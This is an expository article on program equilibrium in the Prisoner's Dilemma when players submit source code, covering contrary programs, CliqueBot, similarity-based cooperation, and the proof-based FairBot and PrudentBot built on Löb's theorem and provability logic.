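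A wrong prediction doesn't always hurt the player who relies on it. Suppose the player returns whatever move P predicts. If P predicts that Contrary will cooperate, the player cooperates and gets −1 while Contrary gets 3. If P predicts that Contrary will defect, the player defects and the payoffs are reversed. Contrary therefore can't exploit a player whose predictor answers D in doubtful cases.

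The argument also works when time is limited. If P needs t steps, Contrary needs only t steps plus the few it takes to reproduce its own text and reverse the answer. For example, suppose P runs a program for a million steps and answers D if the program hasn't returned a move by then. P runs out of time on Contrary, for the same reason the copier did on its twin, and answers D. Contrary then returns C, a little after the millionth step. As with Q, an improved predictor would still get a new contrary program wrong.

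Suppose a contest requires every program to return a move within a fixed time. No entrant can contain a predictor that is right about every possible entrant and finishes with a little time to spare, because the contrary program built from that predictor could also enter. An umpire with more time can still predict every entrant's move.

A contrary program can even do well against its own copy. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a post on LessWrong, describes ContrarianBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. If ContrarianBot found a proof that its copy cooperates, both programs would defect, and the proved statement would be false. A system that proves only true statements therefore contains no such proof, so both searches fail, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. As the post points out,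 this makes "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself" a true statement that the system can't prove.

### What game theorists concluded

Game theorists reached these problems by asking what makes a player rational. The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. He compared a player who assumes that everybody else reasons correctly to a bridge expert who usually loses and blames the others for playing badly. In the same passage, which Barasz and colleagues quote, he suggests modelling players as Turing machines (mathematical models of computer programs) that exchange Gödel numbers before they play. A Gödel number encodes a program's entire text as one number, so this amounts to exchanging source code. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1988) develops the idea of treating rational players as computing machines. Binmore considered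 cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational and did not expect exchanging source code to produce it.

A player has to predict bad play to exploit it, and the contrary program shows that no player that always halts can predict every opponent. *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (Anderlini, 1990) proves the related result that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even when it receives all the relevant information.

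The difficulty appears in games where the best reply depends on what the opponent does. The Prisoner's Dilemma alone can't produce it, because D is the best reply to either move and DefectBot always plays D. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Whatever always-halting program the first player submits, the second can win by submitting one that runs it and chooses the other side. Anderlini's theorem still holds when all the machines are economic optimizers, and he interprets it as showing that one can't always decide whether a player is rational.

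Like the first player in matching pennies, a conditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma tries to match its opponent's move. But many of its opponents are also trying to match its move.

*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) includes a positive result about two agents who know each other's algorithms. They can act rationally and reach a Nash equilibrium if they consider only a natural subset of solvable games and only opponents who also use rational algorithms. Rational play is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. A programmer therefore has to choose which opponents to prepare for, and two programmers who choose differently may write sensible programs that fail to cooperate with each other.

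In a program game played once, every opponent has a best reply, because only four payoffs are possible and some program must achieve the highest one available, though finding that program may be impossible in general. In a game that goes on forever, a strategy must make infinitely many moves. Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that some computable strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have no computable best reply.

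### No program is best against every opponent

Even with perfect prediction, no program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues give a short argument for this. Take any program X, and let Y be a program that defects if its opponent's text is exactly X and cooperates otherwise. X can get at most 0 against Y, while any other program that defects gets 3.

Y only compares two texts, so it always halts and X can easily predict it. But predicting that Y will defect doesn't help X, and neither would more computing power, because Y reacts to X's text and not to its move.

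An opponent can punish or reward any other feature of a program in the same way, such as its length or a word in a comment. It can also reward behaviour that is harmful elsewhere. TrollBot, an example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. A player who wants TrollBot's cooperation must submit a program that would get −1 against DefectBot instead of the 0 it would get by defecting, so no program does as well as possible against both.

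How much this matters depends on which programs are likely to play. Barasz and colleagues think one shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot that arose naturally, but they leave open how to make this reasoning precise. The question doesn't arise for program equilibrium, which requires each program to be a best reply to only one opponent.

### Outcomes that fit both programs

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge avoid the regress by treating each program as a set of conditions on the players' moves instead of running it. They then look for combinations of moves that satisfy all the programs' conditions at once. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program is one condition, and the player cooperates if it holds and defects if it doesn't. The condition may refer to the other player's simultaneous move, or even to the player's own move.

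A combination of moves is a coherent outcome if each player's condition, applied to those moves, produces the move that player is making. Such a combination is a fixed point, since applying the conditions leaves it unchanged. With two players there are only four combinations to check. In this table, player 1's move comes first:

| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
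|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | (always cooperates) | CC |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | CC, DD |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | CC, DC, DD |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | CC, CD, DC, DD |

In the second row, two copiers meet. Simulation never finished in this case, but mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes. In the third row, a copier meets a player who does the opposite of what the copier does. No outcome is consistent there, because the copier must match the other player's move while the other player must do the reverse.

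One advantage of this approach is that the outcomes depend on what the conditions mean, so two players can word the same condition differently without affecting the result. Another is that a player who cooperates if and only if the other does never gets −1 in a coherent outcome.

But a program has to return one move, and the conditions alone don't always determine which. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't give them the algorithm they want. Van der Hoek and colleagues had already answered that the same is true of Nash equilibria, which remain useful even though a game may have several. That is a fair defence of coherence as a description of which outcomes are consistent, but it doesn't help a copier choose between C and D against another copier.

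An umpire could add a rule, such as choosing the coherent outcome with the highest total payoff. Two copiers would then cooperate, but only because the umpire chose that outcome. The rule cannot settle the third row, where any outcome the umpire imposes violates at least one player's program.

Players also can't easily write conditions that exclude mutual defection. To defect coherently against DefectBot, a program must defect when both players are defecting. If two programs both do this, mutual defection is also coherent when they play each other. A player could instead cooperate if and only if "the other player cooperates or I defect". Two players with this condition have only one coherent outcome, mutual cooperation. But the condition has no coherent outcome against DefectBot, because defecting makes it true, which requires the player to cooperate, and cooperating makes it false, which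 requires the player to defect.

Programs may also be unable to produce any of the coherent outcomes. Suppose each player cooperates if and only if the other defects. The coherent outcomes are then CD and DC. But if the players submit identical deterministic programs, both programs receive the same input and return the same move, so neither outcome can occur.

With many players, even finding out whether a coherent outcome exists can take too long. Anyone can quickly check a proposed outcome, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so an efficient method would also solve Circuit-SAT and settle P versus NP. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each variable has its own player, who chooses true or false. Another player's condition contradicts itself whenever the formula is false, so a coherent outcome exists exactly when some choice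 of values makes the formula true. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion combinations of values.

If the players' decisions don't depend on each other in a circle, there is exactly one coherent outcome. It can be found by working out the decisions that depend on nothing, then those that depend only on them, and so on. This covers repeated games in which players respond only to earlier rounds, as in tit-for-tat, where a player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. A single round has no previous move, so two players who each make cooperation depend on the other's move form a circle. Löb's theorem lets FairBot and PrudentBot, which search for proofs, cooperate despite the circle. A player can also avoid the circle by making its move depend only on the text of the opponent's program, which is fixed before either program runs.

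## CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself

The oldest conditional cooperator makes no attempt to predict its opponent. It compares two texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent's source code):
    if the opponent's source code equals CliqueBot's own: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

The economist Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and Howard described one in 1988 in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. According to van der Hoek and colleagues, Howard wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" when given any other. In 2004, Tennenholtz started from the same idea to develop a general theory. The name CliqueBot comes from Barasz and colleagues, who chose it because the program cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to it.

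CliqueBot needs its own text to make the comparison. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in name for it, but in most languages the programmer has to write a quine. Quoting the whole program inside itself can't work, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program that contains it. Instead, the programmer quotes the program with a gap where the quotation belongs, and lets the program fill the gap when it runs:

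```
t = "t = □; mine = t with its first □ replaced by t in quotation marks;
     if opponent = mine return C, otherwise return D";
mine = t with its first □ replaced by t in quotation marks;
if opponent = mine return C, otherwise return D
```

Apart from line breaks, t contains the entire program, with □ in place of the quotation. The second instruction replaces □ with the quotation, so "mine" is the program's full text. The last instruction compares "mine" with the opponent's text.

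### Why neither player gains by switching

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot with identical source text. Each program finds a match and returns C, so each player gets 2. If player 2 submits any other text, player 1's CliqueBot returns D. Player 2 then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, so switching lowers player 2's payoff by at least 2 points. The same holds for player 1, so the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

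CliqueBot never runs its opponent's program, so it makes no difference how clever that program is. CliqueBot only compares the program's text with its own, and because comparing two finite texts always terminates, it halts even against opponents that don't. It defects against every program whose text differs from its own, just as DefectBot would.

### What a match establishes

When the two source texts match, the same deterministic program runs twice on the same input, so both runs must return the same move. CliqueBot can therefore return C without predicting anything. Rice's theorem does not apply, because "has exactly this text" is a syntactic property.

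Barasz and colleagues quote Howard's account of an older argument for cooperation. Two fully rational players in the same position will choose alike, just as two good students given the same arithmetic problem will get the same answer, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and thought it was justified if each player knew the other was similarly able, a claim Barasz and colleagues describe as controversial. CliqueBot doesn't depend on that claim. Anyone can check whether two texts are equal, and the players have a reason to submit CliqueBot because switching loses them 2 points.

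Two programs with the same source code will make the same move if they receive the same inputs and don't use randomness, but you can't tell from the match alone which move it will be. For example, two copies of a program that defects when it finds a match will always defect against each other. If each program can read whether it is acting for player 1 or player 2, the same code can contain different instructions for each player. If the programs randomize, matching code and inputs guarantee only that both choose each move with the same probability.

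### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz uses programs that can randomise and can read which player they act for. The players all submit the same text, which contains an agreed strategy for each player and the strategies the others would use to punish that player. Each program compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its player's agreed strategy. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing i.

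A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it replies as well as it can to their punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 0, because the other player can defect and the best reply is to defect too. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that the payoffs possible in program equilibrium are exactly those that the players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player at least its threat point. No player gains by changing its program's text, because the others would then punish it down to its threat point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no equilibrium can give a player less than 0, because that player could get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot.

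The theorem covers some unequal bargains. Suppose the shared text makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate with probability 2/3. Player 1 gets 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1 on average, and player 2 gets 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3. Player 1 might resent this, but would earn at most 0 by submitting any other text. The pair is still an equilibrium if player 2 cooperates only one time in three, which gives player 1 an average of 0 and player 2 an average of 8/3. We can use the theorem to find which bargains the programs can enforce, but not to predict which one the players will choose.

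### The same program in a different text

Howard noted that adding a few spaces to a program's source code makes it a different "type" of player. If two people write CliqueBot independently, their texts will almost certainly differ somewhere, so both programs will defect. Translating one into another programming language has the same effect. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots would also defect against each other if they encoded programs as numbers in different ways.

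Critch and colleagues call CliqueBot's way of cooperating "fairly trivial" and cite an earlier judgement that it is too fragile for practical use. That judgement seems right for programs written by strangers, but the fragility is less of a problem when both players run the same release of the same software.

Players who have written different CliqueBots can't easily fix the mismatch separately. Either could get 2 by adopting the other's text, but if both do so, they swap programs and still get 0. They have to agree on one text beforehand. A player who then submits something else loses the other's cooperation, so the agreement is more than a promise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* similarly describes legal contracts as devices that make each party's commitment conditional on the other's.

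Another remedy is to give the program a list of approved texts. Two programs can't contain each other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other. They can, however, use the quine's trick to reconstruct both texts from a common template. The list is also awkward to maintain, because adding a newcomer changes the program's own text, and every program that had approved the old version must then change too. Barasz and colleagues object that somebody has to work out in advance which programs will cooperate in return, so all the relevant reasoning takes place outside the program.

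A program could also ignore differences that don't matter, for example by deleting comments and extra spaces before it compares the texts. Mikio Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's program to one that recognises its "kin", where kinship can be any equivalence relation between programs that an algorithm can decide. The programmer has to choose the relation carefully. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether two texts have the same length, but a defector can pad its program to match.

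### Why "same behaviour" cannot replace "same text"

The ideal relation seems to be "behaves as I do", which ignores differences in comments, language and encoding. But behaving like a given program is a nontrivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. Admitting only programs that always halt doesn't solve the problem in general. Even then, no algorithm can decide which programs behave like CooperateBot, because a program does so only if it cooperates with every possible opponent.

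Van der Hoek and colleagues considered this test and rejected it as unrealistic before developing their coherent outcomes. Cooper and colleagues meet a similar obstacle in their work on simulation. They want to know whether a program's move depends on its private random numbers, but this is undecidable by Rice's theorem, so they check instead whether the program reads those numbers at all.

Two programs can cooperate with each other even if they treat some third program differently, so cooperation doesn't require them to behave alike in every case. FairBot and PrudentBot only try to prove that the opponent will make particular moves. CliqueBot is not in their class of "modal agents" because its choice depends on the text of the opponent's source code.

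### Charging for computation time

Tennenholtz banned loops so that every program halts. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ if their program runs for t steps, where δ is slightly less than 1. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a million steps reduce the payoff by about a millionth. A player whose program never halts gets 0. Fortnow's payoffs can't be negative, so his Prisoner's Dilemma adds 1 to each payoff in the one used here, giving 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.

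Fortnow's program also first compares the two programs' texts and plays the agreed move if they match. Otherwise, it runs the opponent, waits for its move, and returns the move that gives the opponent the lowest payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to another program gets at most 1 instead of almost 3.

Fortnow's program can punish more harshly than Tennenholtz's because it sees the opponent's move first. In matching pennies, Tennenholtz's program can only choose heads or tails at random, so a player who broke the agreement still wins half the time. Fortnow's program beats that player every time. It can also support an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. In this game, each player names a whole number, the player with the larger number wins 100, and a tie splits the prize. Fortnow's program names 1 against a matching program, and one more than the opponent's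 number against any other.

Fortnow's programs can also coordinate their random choices. Each player writes a random string of bits into its program, where the text comparison ignores it. The programs combine the two strings by noting where they differ, and use the result to select a pair of moves. The combined string is random as long as either player chose its bits at random, so neither can bias it alone. Two people choosing between two restaurants to meet at could use this method as a shared coin toss. Tennenholtz's programs can't do this, because they randomise independently.

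However, an extra space anywhere outside the place for the random bits still makes Fortnow's program count as different. If two versions differ only by a comment, each finds a mismatch and runs the other, so neither halts, just as with two copiers. Both players then get 0, whereas two CliqueBots that differed by a comment would both defect and get 1 each.

Because computation time reduces payoffs, a player that can guarantee its best possible payoff with one particular move does better to make that move at once than to read the opponent's code first. Fortnow's theorem therefore requires that it be possible for each player to get more than its threat point, calculated without randomisation.

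### Scoring similarity instead of testing equality

CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by a single space, just as it does against one that has nothing in common with it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) replaces this yes-or-no test with a score for how different the players' policies are. Each player submits a policy, which chooses its move based only on that score.

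In their simplest example, a policy consists of a threshold, and it cooperates if the score is at or below that threshold. The score is the distance between the two thresholds plus some noise, drawn separately for each player and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the payoffs used here, a player's cooperation costs that player 1 point and gives the other player 3, so the average payoffs are easy to work out:

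| Player 1's threshold | Player 2's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2, 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 80% | 90% | 1.9, 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. If player 1 lowers its threshold by 0.1, it cooperates 20 percentage points less often, partly because the threshold is lower and partly because the policies are now further apart. Player 1 gains 0.2 points by cooperating less, but it loses 0.3 points because player 2 also cooperates 10 percentage points less often. The equilibrium holds only if a player gains at least twice as much from the other's cooperation as the other gives up by cooperating.

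A small mismatch now reduces the players' payoffs much less. With thresholds of 0.9 and 1, they still get 1.9 and 1.5, whereas two slightly different CliqueBots get nothing. But a policy may sometimes cooperate with a defector, as player 2's does in the third row. The score doesn't prevent exploitation, but it makes exploiting the other player less profitable than copying them.

The players still have to coordinate, because any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, including the one that gives them only 1 point each. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if cooperating gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, and the noise is normally distributed, no equilibrium threshold is above the mean of the noise. Players in equilibrium therefore cooperate at most half the time.

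They also prove a folk theorem: for any outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, some score supports it in equilibrium. It is enough to score the two agreed policies 0 and every other pair 1, which is essentially CliqueBot's test. Such a score can support an unequal bargain in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two times out of three, but it would have to rate those two policies as more alike than a policy and its own copy.

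More natural scores rule this out. Suppose the score is lowest between copies, treats both players alike, and gives little information about a policy once it is high. Then, in symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each move contributes separately to the payoffs, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on.

All of this depends on a score the players can trust. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could provide it, or that the agents might see their policies came from the same code base. The score must also respond to the differences that matter. Counting the edits between two texts would be risky, because changing one letter turns "return C" into "return D". If a player can switch to defection without changing the score, cooperation collapses for the same reason as with undetectable deviations.

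In their experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks and measured the average distance between two networks' outputs over a range of inputs, with noise added. This measure doesn't depend on how the code is written. It also avoids Rice's theorem, because the networks always return an output and the measure only has to estimate how much those outputs differ.

The networks played a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. They took turns learning the best reply to each other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or near mutual defection, because the best reply to an opponent that doesn't yet respond to similarity is to defect. The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation,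 and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The pretrained networks cooperated almost fully at first, but less once they began adapting to each other.

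## FairBot and PrudentBot, which cooperate when a proof exists

To cooperate with opponents written in any style, a program has to establish what their code does, and the most reliable way is by proof. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal system for proving statements about whole numbers. It has axioms for addition and multiplication and a principle of induction, and a computer can check whether a text is a correct proof from them. Because numbers can encode programs and their runs, PA can also prove statements about programs, such as "CooperateBot returns C when given this text". Numbers can encode proofs too, so "PA proves A" is itself a statement about numbers, which logicians write as □A.

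FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(opponent's source code):
    if PA proves "the opponent returns C when given FairBot's source code": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

Suppose that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot returns C only if PA proves that the opponent returns C to it, and in that case the opponent does return C. So FairBot is unexploitable. It gets 2 against CooperateBot, because there is a very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. It gets 0 against DefectBot, because DefectBot never cooperates and so PA cannot prove that it does.

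Two FairBots always cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Without the theorem, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, since each FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other does. This looks like the same circularity that trapped the two copiers.

### Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and showed that it is true but not provable in PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin then asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Three years later, Löb showed that PA proves every such sentence. He did so by proving the more general theorem that if PA proves □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P is true"), then PA proves P.

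By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only if it also proves P. This is surprising because □P → P seems to be a harmless statement of PA's reliability, which one might expect PA to prove for every P.

The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and let S be PA with the extra axiom "not P". S proves that P is false, so it also proves that PA does not prove P. If PA does not prove P, then adding "not P" to PA cannot produce a contradiction, and S proves this too. S therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, S is inconsistent, so "not P" contradicts the axioms of PA, and PA proves P.

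Now take two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 returns C to FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 returns C to FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, show that PA proves each of the following lines:

1. **□A → B, and □B → A.** This is how the programs work. FairBot 2 returns C if PA proves A, and FairBot 1 returns C if PA proves B.
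2. **(□A and □B) → (A and B).** This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. **□(A and B) → (□A and □B).** Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part.
4. **□(A and B) → (A and B).** This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. **A and B.** This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

So PA proves B, which makes FairBot 1 return C, and it proves A, which makes FairBot 2 return C. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, which rules out mutual defection. If the two programs have the same text, A and B are the same statement, which is equivalent to its own provability. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post on proofs of this kind, points out that Henkin asked about this kind of sentence. Gödel's sentence also appears in the game when ContrarianBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, plays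 against a copy of itself.

Because both FairBots are unexploitable and cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium in which each player gets 2. Players who submit FairBot don't have to agree on a text beforehand, as players who submit CliqueBot do. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) gives the example of Howard's CliqueBot, written in BASIC, and McAfee's, specified as a formula of recursion theory. Those two would have defected against each other, but FairBots written in the same two ways would cooperate.

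The FairBots don't need to use the same formal system. They cooperate if both systems contain a common system in which the five-line proof works. For example, Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" would cooperate with one using PA plus "PA is consistent".

A FairBot that searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent can be exploited, because it can prove false statements. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent will always defect, but FairBot can use the axiom to prove that this opponent cooperates, and so FairBot cooperates.

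### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot collects the extra point by adding a test of how the opponent treats DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent's source code):
    if PA proves "the opponent returns C when given PrudentBot's source code"
    and PA+1 proves "the opponent returns D when given DefectBot's source code": return C
    otherwise: return D
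```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. It defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and a sound system cannot prove that it doesn't.

The DefectBot test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects only when a proof is missing. Showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA contains no proof of "DefectBot returns C". PA proves that DefectBot returns D, so if it also proved that DefectBot returns C, it would be inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists therefore amounts to showing that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't do but PA+1 can do in one step. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation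 is easy with Kripke frames*, its author reports being surprised to need a consistency assumption for so obvious a match.

With PA+1, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the DefectBot test. PrudentBot also requires a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, which leads to the same circularity as before. By Löb's theorem, this proof exists when the opponent is FairBot or another PrudentBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with both.

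PA+1 isn't always strong enough for PrudentBot's DefectBot test. If a FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA, proving that it defects against DefectBot requires PA+2. PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, and both players get 0. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the test would cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues observe that using a stronger system for the test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without any loss of safety, as long as that system is sound.

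A program that cooperates with FairBot but not with CooperateBot needs some test involving another program, though one commenter on the Payorian post finds the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". Suppose a program's move depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The program cannot distinguish the two, so it must cooperate with both.

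Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to infect other people, while the virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. The example shows that unconditional cooperation doesn't by itself create a debt, but it is weak evidence about a CooperateBot submitted by a person whose payoff matters. Whether exploiting CooperateBot is justified doesn't affect the equilibrium payoffs, since nobody gains by submitting CooperateBot against PrudentBot and getting −1.

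*modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives FairBot and PrudentBot as an example of a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can do better by changing programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

### Calculating the moves level by level

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent plays against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. The list is empty for FairBot and contains DefectBot for PrudentBot. A modal agent's rule can refer to a move only inside a claim about provability, so "cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates" is allowed, but "cooperate if the opponent cooperates" is not.

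This restriction makes it possible to calculate what any two modal agents will do. The calculation uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement counts as provable at one level if it holds at all lower levels, so every statement counts as provable at level 0, which has no levels below it. One works out both players' moves at level 0, uses them to find the moves at level 1, and continues upwards until the moves stop changing. These final moves are the ones the agents actually make.

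| Meeting | Player | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | either FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| | DefectBot | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |
| | CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |

When two FairBots meet, each returns C at level 0 because the other's cooperation counts as provable there. At level 1, each returns C again because the other cooperated at level 0, the only lower level, and the same happens at every higher level.

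Against DefectBot, FairBot also returns C at level 0, because there are no lower levels to check. At level 1 it checks level 0, where DefectBot defected, so "DefectBot cooperates" is no longer provable. FairBot therefore returns D at level 1 and all higher levels.

CooperateBot always passes PrudentBot's test for cooperation, so only the DefectBot test matters in the third meeting. That test uses PA+1, which excludes level 0, so at level n it requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot at every level from 1 to n − 1. At levels 0 and 1 there is nothing to check, and PrudentBot returns C. From level 2 on, the test includes level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot returns D.

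The table also shows how strong a system is needed to prove each result. PA proves a statement of this kind if it holds at every level, and PA+n proves it if it holds from level n upwards. PA therefore proves that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1, and proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

Each level depends only on the levels below it, so there is always exactly one answer. The coherent outcomes that van der Hoek and colleagues studied had no such guarantee, since a player who copied the other's move had no coherent outcome against one who did the opposite. FairBot and ContrarianBot are the proof-based versions of those two players. Level by level, FairBot's moves are C, D, D, D and so on, while ContrarianBot's are D, D, C, C and so on. FairBot ends up defecting and gets 3, and ContrarianBot cooperates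 and gets −1.

The levels come from the semantics of provability logic, which studies the rules that □ obeys and is usually called GL, after Gödel and Löb. The encyclopedia article *Provability Logic* describes the two theorems that justify the method. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that hold in all finite tree-like arrangements of levels, which gives an algorithm for deciding whether a formula is a theorem. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove in these terms about its own provability. *On GL* (Boolos, 2010) discusses one of the subject's oldest results, a normal form for formulas that contain no unspecified statements. This normal form guarantees that the moves in a table like the one above always stop changing after some level.

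Deciding arbitrary formulas of GL is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But the formulas that describe a meeting between two modal agents contain no unspecified statements, and Arbital's *Provability logic* notes that an algorithm can decide such formulas in polynomial time. According to *A primer on provability logic*, two of the researchers wrote a program that calculates the agents' moves efficiently enough to check the examples in their paper.

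None of this contradicts Rice's theorem, because the calculation starts from a modal formula rather than an arbitrary program. To use it, players would have to submit formulas, much as Tennenholtz's players have to use a language without loops. The language of formulas also has no quantifiers, as *modal combat* explains, so a modal agent can test how an opponent treats DefectBot but can't test whether the opponent is unexploitable, which is a claim about all possible programs.

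### A shorter proof of cooperation

Mutual cooperation can also be proved without Löb's theorem. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains James Payor's lemma that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Here x can be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates.

The proof uses the fact that x implies □x → x, so a proof of x can be turned into a proof of □x → x. By the assumption, a proof of □x → x gives x, so PA proves □x → x. It therefore also proves □(□x → x), and a second use of the assumption gives x. This proof avoids the extra self-referential sentence that the usual direct proof of Löb's theorem has to construct. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this reduces the length or complexity of the proofs by roughly a factor of three.

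The Payorian post uses the lemma to define a version of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". A calculation by levels shows that this version makes the same moves as the original. If it returns C at some level, it also returns C at every lower level, because there is less to check. Its own cooperation is therefore provable at all those lower levels, so the opponent must cooperate at each of them, which is the original FairBot's condition. A follow-up post from July 2026 is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". The lemma's advantage is shorter proofs, which matter when programs have limited resources for finding them.

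### Agents that respond only to behaviour

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move against it. They show that a modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it responds to the text of its opponent's source code, so it can treat equivalent opponents differently.

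The definition requires provable sameness, which is stricter than sameness. For example, an agent might cooperate if and only if PA is consistent. Assuming PA is consistent, this agent cooperates with everybody, as CooperateBot does. But PA can't prove that the agent will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it while cooperating with CooperateBot.

An opponent that responds to a program's exact text can exploit JustBot. JustBot contains FairBot's source code and cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two make the same move against every opponent. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates with it. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents can't treat it differently from FairBot.

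Even among modal agents, no program is best against every opponent. If two modal agents make different moves against some modal agent W, then another modal agent can cooperate with one and defect against the other by searching for a proof of how its opponent plays against W. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot.

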